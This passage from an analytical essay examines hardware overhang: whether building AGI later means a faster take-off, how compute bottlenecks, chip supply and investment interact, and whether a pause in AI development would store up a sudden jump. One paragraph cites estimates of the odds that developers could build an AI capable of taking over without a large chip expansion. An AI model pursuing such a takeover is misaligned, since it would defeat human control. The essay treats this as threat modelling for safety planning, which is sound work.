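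Neither formula includes the amount of hardware, so in this model a larger stock of chips can't turn a fading process into a runaway one. More chips do increase research output, by an amount that depends on how many of the tasks AI can perform. The table applies Tadepalli's formula for research output, with his value of 0.61 for σ, to a laboratory whose AI compute is equivalent to 10 times its human staff and to one with 32 times as much. It lists output as a multiple of what the human staff could do alone.

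| Share of research tasks AI can do | Output with AI compute worth 10 times the staff | Output with AI compute worth 320 times the staff | Gain from 32 times the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.7 | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 11 | 132 | 12 times |
| 99% | 11 | 318 | 29 times |

When AI does 50% of the tasks, the extra hardware barely speeds up research, because human researchers still do the other half and limit the pace. At 99%, almost all of the extra hardware translates into faster research. Premise 3 is therefore much stronger for a system that can replace researchers almost completely than for one that does half of their work. An AGI could by definition do nearly all of the tasks, so the lower rows apply to it. But if AI takes over research gradually, much of the acceleration may come before any system meets that definition.

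### Compute as a bottleneck

Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers. These AIs also need compute for experiments, and Davidson considered this the strongest objection to a fast software take-off. A million AIs with good ideas still have to wait if each idea needs a test that occupies thousands of chips for weeks. Some economists he talked to thought bottlenecks like this might limit progress to two or three times its normal pace, however much AI labour there was.

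He thought that abundant labour would partly overcome the problem. AI researchers could find bugs before an experiment started, stop experiments as soon as they had learned enough, and spend weeks analysing each result. Some improvements also need little compute, such as better prompts and better tools for existing models. In Forethought's 2025 paper *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, he still called compute the best objection.

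Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace compute. They got opposite answers from two models. In their basic model, labour and compute are substitutes, so enough AI labour could make up for a lack of chips. In the other, which accounts for the growth of the largest AI models, they are complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other.

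The disagreement is mainly about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Chan and colleagues conclude that a software explosion would probably be impossible if they do, and that nobody has enough data to say whether they do. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at full scale, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models and might get better at it.

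*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that compute for training new models can also run short, and without that compute better algorithms don't turn into better AI. Training also takes time, and the longest runs now last three months or more. Davidson pointed out that a laboratory making very fast progress needn't wait that long. If its software had become 10,000 times more efficient, it could train for one month instead of three and still get an improvement equivalent to about 3,300 times more compute.

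Compute bottlenecks support premise 3 and are a reason to take hardware overhang more seriously, although people usually cite them to argue that an intelligence explosion won't happen. If AI research needs a lot of compute for experiments, a late AGI with many spare chips will improve faster than an early one with few, as Shulman and Sandberg expected. This may not hold if the late AGI is itself much larger than an early one would have been, because its experiments might need to be proportionally larger and the additional hardware would then gain it little.

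According to Greenblatt and Mallen, a developer that had to expand the world's chip production more than tenfold before it had an AI capable of taking over would need new factories, which take years to build. Chip-makers and their governments would see what was happening and could demand a say. But Greenblatt and Mallen think this safeguard will probably be missing. If AI surpasses top human experts before 2040, they think there is about a 75% chance that developers could build an AI capable of taking over without a large AI-driven expansion of chip production.

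Hardware overhang is one of the routes they consider, since a developer might buy up existing chips or have factories switch from making phone chips to AI chips. Another is a software explosion, to which they give about even odds. A third is a burst of faster software progress that fades before it becomes an explosion but is large enough anyway. A sceptic replied that AI has historically improved by scaling up hardware, spending and algorithms together, and saw no reason why algorithms should suddenly pull ahead. That describes the past fairly, but people did nearly all of the research then, and Chan and colleagues report that AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies. They judge that the resulting productivity gains were still too small for an explosion as of September 2026, though they expected newer systems to be getting close.

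### When more hardware means a harder take-off

Premise 3 holds when AI can do nearly all AI research, the spare chips can run the new software, and progress depends on having enough compute for copies or experiments. Then an early AGI would soon run short of chips while a late one would not, and the difference between them could be as large as Shulman and Sandberg feared. The premise is weakest when people still do a large part of the research, because their work would limit progress even with extra chips.

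If software improvements strongly accelerate further software improvements, a later AGI would still take off faster, but an early one would take off within months anyway. Building AGI sooner would then give up years of preparation for a take-off that was only slightly less abrupt, whether it went well or badly. Tadepalli's 49% and Greenblatt and Mallen's even odds are rough estimates of how likely such strong feedback is, and both are too high for anyone to rely on an early AGI taking off slowly. The case for hurrying is better if the first AGI is very expensive to run and software returns are below 1, since hardware would then set the pace of the take-off, and an early start would give people more time with AI that was already powerful enough to study.

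## Whether hardware piles up unused, and whether faster AI work adds to it

When Shulman and Sandberg set out the overhang argument in 2010, AI was a negligible part of the chip market. They could reasonably assume that hardware would improve at its own pace while AI researchers looked for insights. The argument therefore assumes that hardware gets cheaper and more plentiful whether or not AI improves, and that people can build AGI sooner without adding to the stock of chips. Since 2022, AI companies have become the main buyers of some of the scarcest chip components, which makes both premises harder to defend.

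### How fast the hardware is growing

Analysts count AI hardware in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of an Nvidia H100 chip. Chip-makers had sold about 20 million units by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI earlier estimated that the world's total had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

The overhang argument depends on how much of this growth would have happened without AI. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of estimates updated in November, reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year and that performance per dollar grows 49% a year. Dividing 2.5 by 1.49 gives about 1.7, so spending must also be growing roughly 70% a year. Measured in doublings, higher spending accounts for a little over half of the growth in computing power, and better value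 accounts for the rest. Hardly anyone would be spending that extra money if AI had not advanced since 2022.

Some of the improvement in value may come from AI's success too. Epoch AI puts the historical rate of improvement at about 30% a year, well below the recent 49%. But the recent figure covers only about three years, in which value barely changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A single jump isn't enough to show that AI spending has permanently sped up chip design.

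Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, faster than the supply of chips. Developers achieved this by using more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips, and their training costs rose about 3.5-fold a year. The power drawn by OpenAI's data centres also rose, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Worldwide, AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts by January 2026, about twice as much as New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

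Companies planned to keep increasing their spending. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres, had been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year and told investors to expect similar growth in 2026. In May, Epoch AI expected worldwide capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of the world's output. It also projected, in its *AI data centers* summary, that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would need reserves or outside money to keep building at the same pace.

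### AI's share of the world's chip output

An AI chip needs a logic die to do the calculations, high-bandwidth memory to feed it data, and advanced packaging to join the two. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of the most advanced logic dies.

In 2025, AI couldn't have quickly expanded from its 12% share of logic production by taking over what phones and laptops use, because the extra dies would have had no memory or packaging. Without that bottleneck, the shift would allow roughly an eightfold expansion, and factories can relieve such a bottleneck within a few years. The packaging capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, grew nearly fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025.

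AI is also using up the reserve of logic-chip capacity. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports a forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis that AI will use about 86% of the capacity of TSMC's N3 process by 2027. The 12% covers a wider group of processes, so the two figures can't be read as a trend. Greenblatt and Mallen counted a switch from phone chips to AI chips among the ways a developer might suddenly expand, but as AI takes up more of the production lines, less capacity is left to switch.

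### From spare chips to a shortage

Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the world had something very like a hardware overhang, as Steve Newman describes in Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). Factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily adapt them to train language models. They could also switch production from other chips. Newman says AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022. That is probably too high, because his own doubling time of seven months gives less than 200-fold growth.

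By the spring of 2026, most of the spare computing capacity was gone. People had started using AI agents, which can work for hours on a single request, and a software engineer running several of them could use more compute in a day than a casual ChatGPT user does in a year. AI companies tightened their usage limits. Rents for four-year-old H100s, which had been falling as the chips aged, began to rise sharply. This is good evidence against large numbers of chips sitting unused, because an owner who can rent out an old chip at a rising price has no reason to leave it switched off.

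Estimates of total supply and demand are less clear-cut. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model. These chips made up about 40% of AI computing power at the end of 2025. The estimate assumes that each batch of requests takes as long as the slower of two steps, doing the calculations or moving data in and out of memory, and is then corrected using 111 real test runs. The chips could produce about 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a second if requests were short, but only 500 million if each request had a very long input, as agents' requests often do.

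Those chips could handle all the world's AI traffic, about 5 billion tokens a second including input, if requests were short or medium-length. A shortage would therefore first affect agents, whose requests are longer. Demand seemed to be growing about tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, although the demand figure relies on rough proxies such as Google's token counts. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a higher figure for the past year's growth in capacity for agents, 4.6-fold, but that is still well below tenfold.

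Chips already in use still count towards an overhang in AI Impacts' sense, because people could divert them. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and OpenAI used 10% to 15%. Much of the rest ran systems like those that choose posts for social media feeds. If OpenAI had found the software for AGI that winter, it could have expanded its compute at most seven- to tenfold, by obtaining every other AI chip in the world.

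Leading AI developers have less and less room to increase their share of the world's compute. Epoch AI gives the example of two developers that start with a combined 20% and grow their compute a third faster than the world's total. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five, and from then on they couldn't grow much faster than the chip industry.

### How long new supply takes

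A developer that suddenly had unlimited money would still have to wait. Epoch AI used data up to mid-2025 to estimate how long the wait would be at different levels of investment.

| Investment in compute | What the developer needs | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Purchased chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
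| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip plant | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip plant | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of delay. Investors will probably also expand in steps, to see what each round earns before paying for the next. If the trends of mid-2025 continued, someone would own a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer delays push that back to about 2035. Some builders are much faster than the table suggests. For example, xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

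The predicted slowdown hasn't clearly begun. New computing power grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees signs of a further fall in growth, but these aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

Long delays in getting new hardware are reassuring because they make it hard for the builders of an AGI to multiply their hardware in a few months, but hardware ordered before AGI would also keep arriving afterwards. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, more than twice the capacity of the largest data centre of late 2026. Sandberg imagined that the builders of an early AGI would have to wait for Moore's law to bring better hardware, but if AGI arrived in 2028, new data centres would more likely be opening every few months.

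### How AI progress pays for more chips

The release of ChatGPT is the clearest example of AI progress adding to the stock of chips. Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in the following year. Similarly, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter in early 2026. It then signed large new contracts with Amazon and Google and agreed to rent one whole data centre and part of another from its competitor xAI for up to $15 billion a year.

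So hurrying has two effects on the hardware that exists when AGI arrives. It brings the date forward, which leaves less time for chips to accumulate, and it attracts money, which makes them accumulate faster. Suppose that the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, and that some piece of work brings AGI forward by *d* years and the whole chip build-out forward by *s* years. The stock on the day AGI arrives then changes by a factor of

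2.5^(*s* − *d*)

If a popular product brought AGI forward by one year and the build-out by eighteen months, there would be about 1.6 times as many chips when AGI arrived as there would otherwise have been. There would be only 0.4 times as many if a secret algorithm brought AGI forward by a year without attracting any investment. These numbers are invented, and *s* and *d* would be very hard to measure for a real product. Anyone who wants to hurry to reduce the overhang is assuming that AGI moves forward by more than the build-out does (*d* is larger than *s*), which is far from obvious for the products of the past four years.

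Published software research may also lead people to buy more chips, because they find new uses for AI when a better method makes it cheaper to run.

Still, the boom has probably reduced the overhang in Stein-Perlman's sense, meaning how far laboratories could scale up at short notice, even though there are now vastly more chips. In 2022, somebody with the right software and enough money could have turned the world's graphics-chip factories over to AI within a year or two. The boom has since used up much of that spare capacity.

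### The dispute over Altman's chip plans

In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was talking to the United Arab Emirates and other investors about raising up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. Even 1% of that would nearly have doubled the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment. Epoch AI recalls that investors and manufacturers reacted with disbelief. Safety-minded readers objected that only a year earlier Altman had given a smaller compute overhang as a reason to want AGI soon.

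Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued that nobody can use the overhang as a reason to hurry while trying to multiply investment in hardware. The blogger Scott Alexander was milder, saying his impression was that OpenAI genuinely cared about safety, but only as far as this was compatible with scaling up as fast as possible.

Some forum commenters defended the plan by arguing that only idle chips are dangerous. One compared them to stored barrels of diesel, which all burn at once when someone drops a match. On this view, if every new chip goes straight into a data centre, AI improves steadily and its developers find the faults as they go. The same commenter expected chips designed for today's models to be of little use to a very different kind of AI.

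The 2026 shortage supports the first part of this defence, since new chips are put to use immediately. But being in use doesn't make them safe, because their owners could switch them to a better system as soon as somebody found one. The part about specialised chips may be right if AGI needs a radically different design. So far, though, older chips have handled new models well enough that customers are paying more to run 2026 models on 2022 hardware.

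Steven Byrnes answered the defenders with two thought experiments. If everyone slept for twenty years, AGI would come twenty years later and take off just as fast as it would have otherwise. If a century of technical progress happened overnight, AGI would arrive the next day and take off very fast. He concluded that neither delay nor haste slows take-off in itself. He argued that anyone who wants a slow take-off should work out what is holding back dangerous AI and avoid speeding that up. Most people who expect AGI to come from scaling current methods think the constraint is largely the number of chips. Byrnes also doubted that new factories would make only specialised chips, since their owners would make whatever sold best. One defender conceded that he might have overstated the idea that advancing every technology at once removes every overhang.

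Others defended Altman on grounds that don't depend on an overhang. One suggested that he thinks faster AI is good for people alive today. Another supposed that having its own chips would help OpenAI keep its lead, but a reader objected that the plan was to build many factories, not to make special chips for OpenAI. Altman's later data centre deals fit the aim of keeping a lead better than the chip plan did. Newman thinks the deals may give OpenAI an important advantage in the shortage, because they secured capacity for several years.

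The critics could have added that if a new chip plant takes four to five years to build, factories begun in 2024 would have started adding to supply around 2029. They would have done little to speed up an AGI that arrived in 2028, but would have greatly increased the supply of chips just after it.

### How fast algorithms improve

Better algorithms add to an overhang just as extra chips do, but estimates of how quickly they improve vary widely. Epoch AI's estimate for pre-training, described earlier, is about threefold a year. Newman writes that the leading American laboratories have cut the cost of a given level of capability tenfold a year. Over five years, the second rate gives a gain about 400 times as large.

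The estimates differ partly because the threefold figure measures the compute needed to train a model to a given standard, while the tenfold figure measures the cost of using one. That cost also falls when chips get cheaper and when developers find ways to match a large model's performance with a small one. Removing the 49% annual improvement in chips reduces the tenfold figure to about 6.7-fold. Epoch AI found that capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power therefore did about 1.8 times as much work, though some of that gain may come from faster memory.

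Running the same model more efficiently can increase output only by a limited amount. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model guesses the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, which multiplies total output by 1.6 to 2. In the test runs behind Epoch AI's estimate of token supply, software achieved about 65% of the chips' rated calculation speed and about 30% of their rated memory speed. Perfect software would therefore get between 1.5 and 3.3 times as much output from the same chips and model. A much larger software gain after AGI would have to come from better models.

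Estimates also depend on the size of the training runs that researchers compare. Suppose a new method saves half of the compute in a run of 10^22 operations but nine-tenths in a run of 10^26. Researchers would measure a twofold gain at the smaller size and a tenfold gain at the larger. As mentioned earlier, MIT FutureTech found that most of the past decade's gains in pre-training depended on scale in this way.

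If researchers need large clusters to find many of the better methods, and larger ones to benefit from them, then some of what looks like software progress comes from having more chips, and it will slow down when the largest training runs stop growing so quickly. This also weakens the most attractive argument for hurrying, that researchers could reach AGI sooner through insight alone while the stock of chips is still small. An AGI built late would gain more from its extra hardware than you would expect from the number of chips. On the other hand, a small group with a modest computer would be less likely to build AGI by surprise.

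### AGI in two years or in ten

If AGI arrives in late 2028 and chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the world will have about six times as much AI computing power as in late 2026. If spending stops growing now and chip performance per dollar improves by only 30% a year, the world will have about three times as much. Hardly any of it will be idle. At the pace in Epoch AI's example, the two leading developers would have nearly half of it between them, so either could expand its computing power about fourfold by obtaining everyone else's.

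An early AGI would be short of hardware only if each copy needed an extremely large amount of it. In late 2025, chips could produce 500 million tokens a second for long requests, enough to run about 14 million copies of a model like Kimi K2.6 at 35 tokens a second each. An AGI that needed a thousand times as much hardware per copy could still run 14,000 copies on those chips. Any shortage might not last long, because its builders could expect the world's stock of chips to more than double in the following year, although the older trend that CITP describes would give them only 60% more.

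The present trend can't continue for ten years without a transformed economy. Yearly sales of computing power would have to grow about 9,500-fold, and yearly spending would have to grow about 180-fold, from $1 trillion to $180 trillion, which is more than the world now produces in a year. If spending instead levels off at today's rate while chips keep improving by 30% to 49% a year per dollar, the stock in 2036 will be roughly 35 to 100 times today's, or somewhat less after old chips wear out. If spending levels off a couple of years later, perhaps 10 to 50 times as much hardware would be available to an AGI in 2036 as to one in 2028.

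These chips would probably be in use too, and a few developers would already control most of them. The builders of a late AGI could therefore start with far more copies but would have less room to expand afterwards, because the stock of chips would be growing much more slowly than it is now. Sandberg was right that a late AGI would have more hardware available, but wrong to expect slow growth in chips after an early one.

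Hardware is most likely to pile up unused after a crash in AI investment. If AI disappoints its investors, owners may be left with data centres they can't fill, and somebody who then found the missing insight needed for AGI could rent them cheaply. A bigger boom before the crash would leave more chips idle. Those chips wouldn't stay useful forever. Before the chip shortage, people usually assumed a useful life of three to five years. The factories that make them would remain, though.

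## Whether a pause stores up a sudden jump

A crash in AI investment could leave spare hardware unused until better software arrived. A pause in AI development could do the same if chip-makers kept making better chips while the labs paused. When the pause ended, the labs could use several years of better chips at once. Some opponents of a pause conclude that pausing would be more dangerous than continuing.

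### The case against pausing

*AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023), written for a debate week on the EA Forum, argues that a pause could lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Between 2006 and 2021, computing performance per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years. At that rate, chips of the same price would be 16 times as fast after a ten-year pause and 256 times as fast after a twenty-year one. If governments lifted the pause all at once, laboratories could train on the better chips immediately. Belrose expected AI to improve so abruptly that researchers would have little time to notice and correct faults, and thought that almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI came from fast take-offs like this.

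Belrose doubted that governments would ever agree on an ideal pause, which would cover every country, end slowly, and possibly cover chips too. Chips have so many other uses that banning better ones would be very unpopular, and most pause proposals in 2023 left them out. Some countries would refuse to join, and as they caught up, political pressure would grow until governments lifted the pause in a hurry.

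Bostrom includes the overhang in a list of fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. The overhang he describes includes algorithms as well as chips, and he adds that a sudden jump would give people no chance to get used to weaker AI before stronger AI arrived. In his most extreme case, the pause lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware, when nobody could control it any more. Other harms on the list don't involve hardware. For example, a pause that comes too early might look pointless and make people less willing to pause when it would help, and one that exempts national security might push AI work into the military. Bostrom doesn't say how likely any of these harms are, and he favours a short pause in many of the cases he models.

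Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, argued that the potential jump grows the longer a pause lasts, and that fear of it could make society unwilling to lift the pause. But laboratories can't jump ahead while the pause is in force, so worries about a permanent pause and worries about a sudden jump mostly concern different futures.

The weak version of this argument is that a pause gains less time than it lasts, which is true if laboratories catch up at all afterwards. The strong version, which Belrose defends, is that a pause is more dangerous than no pause. Evidence that laboratories would partly catch up isn't enough to support the strong version, because a pause that gains only half its length still gains time. Belrose also relies on other harms, such as research moving to less careful countries, which could make a pause harmful even without an overhang.

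### What catching up does to the time gained

Suppose AI capability starts at level 0, rises one level a year, and becomes dangerous at level 4. Without a pause, it reaches that level in year 4. Now suppose a pause holds it at level 1 from year 1 to year 4. The effect of the pause depends on how fast AI improves afterwards.

| Progress after the pause | Danger begins | Time spent below level 3 | Time between levels 3 and 4 |
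|---|---|---|---|
| No pause at all | Year 4 | 3 years | 1 year |
| Old speed | Year 7 | 6 years | 1 year |
| Double speed | Year 5.5 | 5 years | 6 months |
| Instant catch-up | Year 4 | 4 years | None |

At double speed, the three-year pause delays danger by eighteen months. Safety researchers get two more years with weaker systems but lose six months with nearly dangerous ones. The strong version is true in this case only if a month of work on the nearly dangerous systems is worth more than four months on the weaker ones. With instant catch-up, the pause gains no time. It replaces a year of work on nearly dangerous systems with a year on weaker ones, so it does harm if the nearly dangerous systems are even slightly more useful to study.

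More generally, suppose a pause of *P* years begins when danger is *D* years away at the old speed, and progress afterwards is *m* times as fast. If AI hasn't returned to its old trend before it becomes dangerous, the pause gains

*P* − *D*(1 − 1/*m*) years

In the example, *P* and *D* are both 3, so triple speed would leave a gain of one year and tenfold speed a gain of less than four months. Laboratories that only return to the old trend never reach the dangerous level earlier than they would have without a pause. A pause could bring danger forward only if it also had some other effect, such as driving research to a country that then went faster than anyone had before.

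The timing of the pause also matters, because a late pause gives researchers more useful time but risks a more dangerous jump when it ends. If the pause runs from year 3 to year 6, researchers have three extra years with level 3 systems, and danger begins at least two years later than it would have, however fast the laboratories catch up. But if they catch up instantly, AI goes straight from level 3 to level 6, well past the point where it becomes dangerous.

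### Whether laboratories would catch up

In the AI Impacts post on overhang, Stein-Perlman argues that a limit on training leads to a jump only if governments lift it suddenly or laboratories evade it, and only if the laboratories can then catch up to where they would have been without it. He thinks the outcome would fall somewhere between catching up fully and resuming progress at the old rate, but he doesn't know where.

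The same uncertainty affects how much of its lead a laboratory would lose by pausing alone. Its lead would shrink by the full length of the pause if it could only resume at its old rate, but by much less if it could catch up afterwards. So the less someone expects an overhang, the more reason they have to worry that a pause would reduce the most careful laboratory's lead.

The compute used in leading training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, so a laboratory that skipped three years of growth would need 125 times as much to return to the trend. At Belrose's rate of improvement, a dollar would buy only 2.3 times as much computing performance by then. The laboratory would have to make up the remaining factor of about 54 by spending more, training for longer or taking chips from other work. A short pause therefore creates only a small overhang from better chips, and any large jump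 would have to come mainly from more spending or from chips bought for other purposes.

Laboratories have been able to raise their spending because AI kept improving. Stein-Perlman points out that better models attract revenue, investors and talented staff, help with research, and produce useful data. A pause would interrupt all of this, so he thinks AI progress is even less likely to catch up fully afterward than it first seems. On the other hand, he notes that frightening new capabilities can turn the public or governments against AI, and a pause would postpone that reaction too.

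However, companies might still buy many chips during a pause. If the law stopped them from training larger models but let them keep selling their existing ones, they would need more chips to serve more customers. When the pause ended, they could move many of those chips to training and serve fewer customers for a few months. The jump would still take months, because the longest training runs already last three months or more, and a company would probably try one or two intermediate sizes first.

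How the pause ends matters just as much. A limit might expire on a fixed date, or courts might strike it down. A government might repeal it in alarm at a foreign rival's progress, as the Soviet satellite Sputnik alarmed the United States. Stein-Perlman says that if a limit is permanent and nobody can evade it, it doesn't matter how fast laboratories could grow without it. That is true of training compute, but researchers might still reach AGI under the limit if they found good enough algorithms.

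### The search for overhangs in other technologies

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger looked for a past technology that had stopped improving for some outside reason, such as a war or a law, while something it depended on kept getting better. If the overhang argument applied to such a technology, it should have improved unusually fast once the obstacle was gone, until it was back on its old trend.

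He went through several hundred graphs from two collections. The Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which give a technology's cost and production over time. The other collection has 21 case studies of technologies that might have improved in sudden jumps. When a graph showed a pause followed by growth, he tried to find out what had caused each. He also considered products that governments had banned and later legalized. His answer to the question in the title was no.

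The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during the pause, though private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. Progress didn't resume in earnest until 1963, when a jet-powered car broke the record. The record then rose very quickly for two years, but it stalled again without quite reaching the pre-war trend. Heninger adds that few people spend much on breaking this record. If it had mattered more, someone might have put a jet engine in a car sooner.

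Progress in optical cables fits the expected pattern better, with a clear trend, a pause and a rapid return to the trend. But the pause occurred because the next generation of cables needed three design changes to work together. Particle accelerators also improved in bursts as physicists exhausted one design and moved to another. These cases show that a field can stall and then leap forward by itself, which is closer to Sandberg's worry about a missing insight than to a pause imposed by law.

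Past bans don't support the overhang argument either. The United States prohibited alcohol from 1920 to 1933 while industrial methods kept improving, yet Americans drank less afterwards than they had before. Heninger couldn't find reliable figures for the cost of making alcohol, so this is only indirect evidence that there was no sudden improvement. He also mentions nuclear power, whose construction costs were falling in the 1960s until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Its supporters say looser rules could cut costs tenfold, but none predict the millionfold fall needed to return costs to the old trend. These are only expectations, since nobody has tried loosening the rules.

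### How much the missing examples prove

A reader of the AI Impacts study objected that most technologies are limited by research in their own field, whereas AI may be limited by compute, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. If so, past technologies are a poor guide to AI. The land speed record is the closest case to AI in this respect, because a faster car depends heavily on its engine. It is also the only case Heninger found in which faster growth followed a pause with an outside cause.

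Commenters in the LessWrong discussion *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* proposed a more serious counterexample. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to stop building new battleship fleets, while aircraft and aircraft carriers kept improving. The treaty lapsed in 1936, and between 1940 and 1945 the US Navy's total tonnage rose nearly sixfold. One commenter estimated that its carrier strength rose about eightfold.

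Heninger looked into this and found signs of an overhang in the figures for the US Navy and perhaps the Italian navy, but not for any other great power. A naval history blogger then persuaded him that the figures were unreliable and in places wrong by a factor of ten. A simpler explanation for the growth is that the United States was at war and would have built many ships anyway. A country in an AI race might spend just as freely after a pause, but then the race would cause much of the jump.

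Very few of the study's several hundred graphs show a technology that an outside force stopped while its main input kept improving. Even if such pauses reliably cause an overhang, the study had few chances to observe one. It is a good reason not to assume that fast growth follows a pause, but a much weaker reason to think that it wouldn't in AI. Heninger still considers a hardware overhang plausible, but thinks AI progress would more probably resume at its old rate or a slower one.

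He suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom remove restrictions completely. In 1974, for example, scientists in the United States halted all experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Guidelines replaced the ban a year later, but the rules are still stricter than they were before 1974. A ban can also drive away investors and students, and students take longer than investors to come back.

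Heninger's last reason is that a pause would reduce demand for AI chips, so chips would improve more slowly. This argument is stronger now than in 2023, when he made it, because AI has since become the main source of demand for some scarce chip components. But it applies only if the pause makes companies buy fewer chips. Customers are already short of compute for AI agents, so a limit on training alone might hardly reduce chip orders.

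### Limits on training, chips and research

Pause proposals differ in what they stop. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide system of rules and technical controls that would prevent training runs above a set amount of compute. Under such a limit, chip-makers could still add hardware and researchers could still improve algorithms. AI would keep improving, as in the earlier example of a five-year cap, and might become dangerous before the limit ended.

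More chips also make cheating quicker, and that danger begins long before the pause ends. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries, one six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it waited two years, growth in computing power would cut that to less than six months. As the time to react gets shorter, the countries have to spend more on inspections to deter cheating. In Gan's example, the inspections cost more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of inspections would extend that to almost 32 months.

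These figures illustrate the problem and don't predict how long a real agreement would last. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months during the pause, but it would grow more slowly if the pause reduced investment or the agreement limited chips. Still, the result is discouraging for long pauses. The AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts and scenarios about AI, has proposed that the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. Unless inspections became much cheaper or chip growth slowed, the agreement in Gan's example would end well before the five years were over.

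*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would do more than limit training. It would track new AI chips, which is feasible because few companies make them, and check whether owners were training new models or running existing ones. It would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes compliance with the treaty harder to verify. Small training runs would need no approval or monitoring.

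Tracking chips makes a limit on training harder to evade, but doesn't by itself reduce the number of chips that laboratories can use when the limit ends. A cap on chip production would reduce that number, but it would also hurt everyone who wanted more chips to run existing AI, and Belrose thought any limit on hardware would be politically difficult because chips have so many other uses. A tax on AI chips would be a milder way to reduce the supply. Stein-Perlman notes that policies that make compute more expensive or slow the spread of ideas don't create an overhang the way a temporary cap on training can.

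Restrictions on research address the algorithmic part of the overhang. They are harder to enforce than limits on training, because a few people can work on an idea without a large data centre. But if most of the important methods help mainly in large training runs, as MIT FutureTech's results suggest, limits on training would already hold back much of this research, and research restrictions could focus on the few methods that work well at small scale.

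The interwar naval agreements suggest how countries might behave under a treaty limiting AI. According to a summary that a LessWrong commenter quoted, the United States developed better technology within the weight limits, Britain exploited a loophole, Italy misreported the weight of its ships and Japan withdrew. The AI equivalents would be, respectively, more efficient training, many small models in place of one large one, secret data centres and open withdrawal.

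Belrose objects even to a treaty that works, because she thinks a global authority strong enough to enforce it would unacceptably increase the risk of permanent tyranny. The risk depends on what inspectors would have to watch. Large data centres are hard to hide, and governments already control nuclear material without a world police state. If better algorithms and cheaper chips made it possible to build dangerous AI on ordinary computers, inspectors would have to watch far more people. So a treaty that lets chips and algorithms keep improving will probably need more intrusive enforcement the longer it lasts.

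### Ending a pause gradually

Stein-Perlman recommends thinking about how a limit will end before adopting it. He prefers a ceiling that rises gradually, or safety checks on large training runs, to a ceiling that disappears after a few years. In the earlier example, a ceiling that rose by one level a year from year 4 would delay the danger until year 7, whatever hardware the laboratories had.

Belrose thought that a gradual release would solve only part of the problem, because the hardware that laboratories could legally use would still grow faster than normal. This is correct if the aim is to return to the old trend, but the difference may be modest. Suppose that a ten-year pause leaves laboratories sixteenfold behind, and that governments let them catch up over the next ten years, while chips improve another sixteenfold. The hardware a given budget can legally buy then grows 256-fold, doubling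 every 15 months instead of every 30 months as it did before the pause. If the catch-up took twenty years, it would double every 20 months. It is more worrying that politicians might abandon the schedule.

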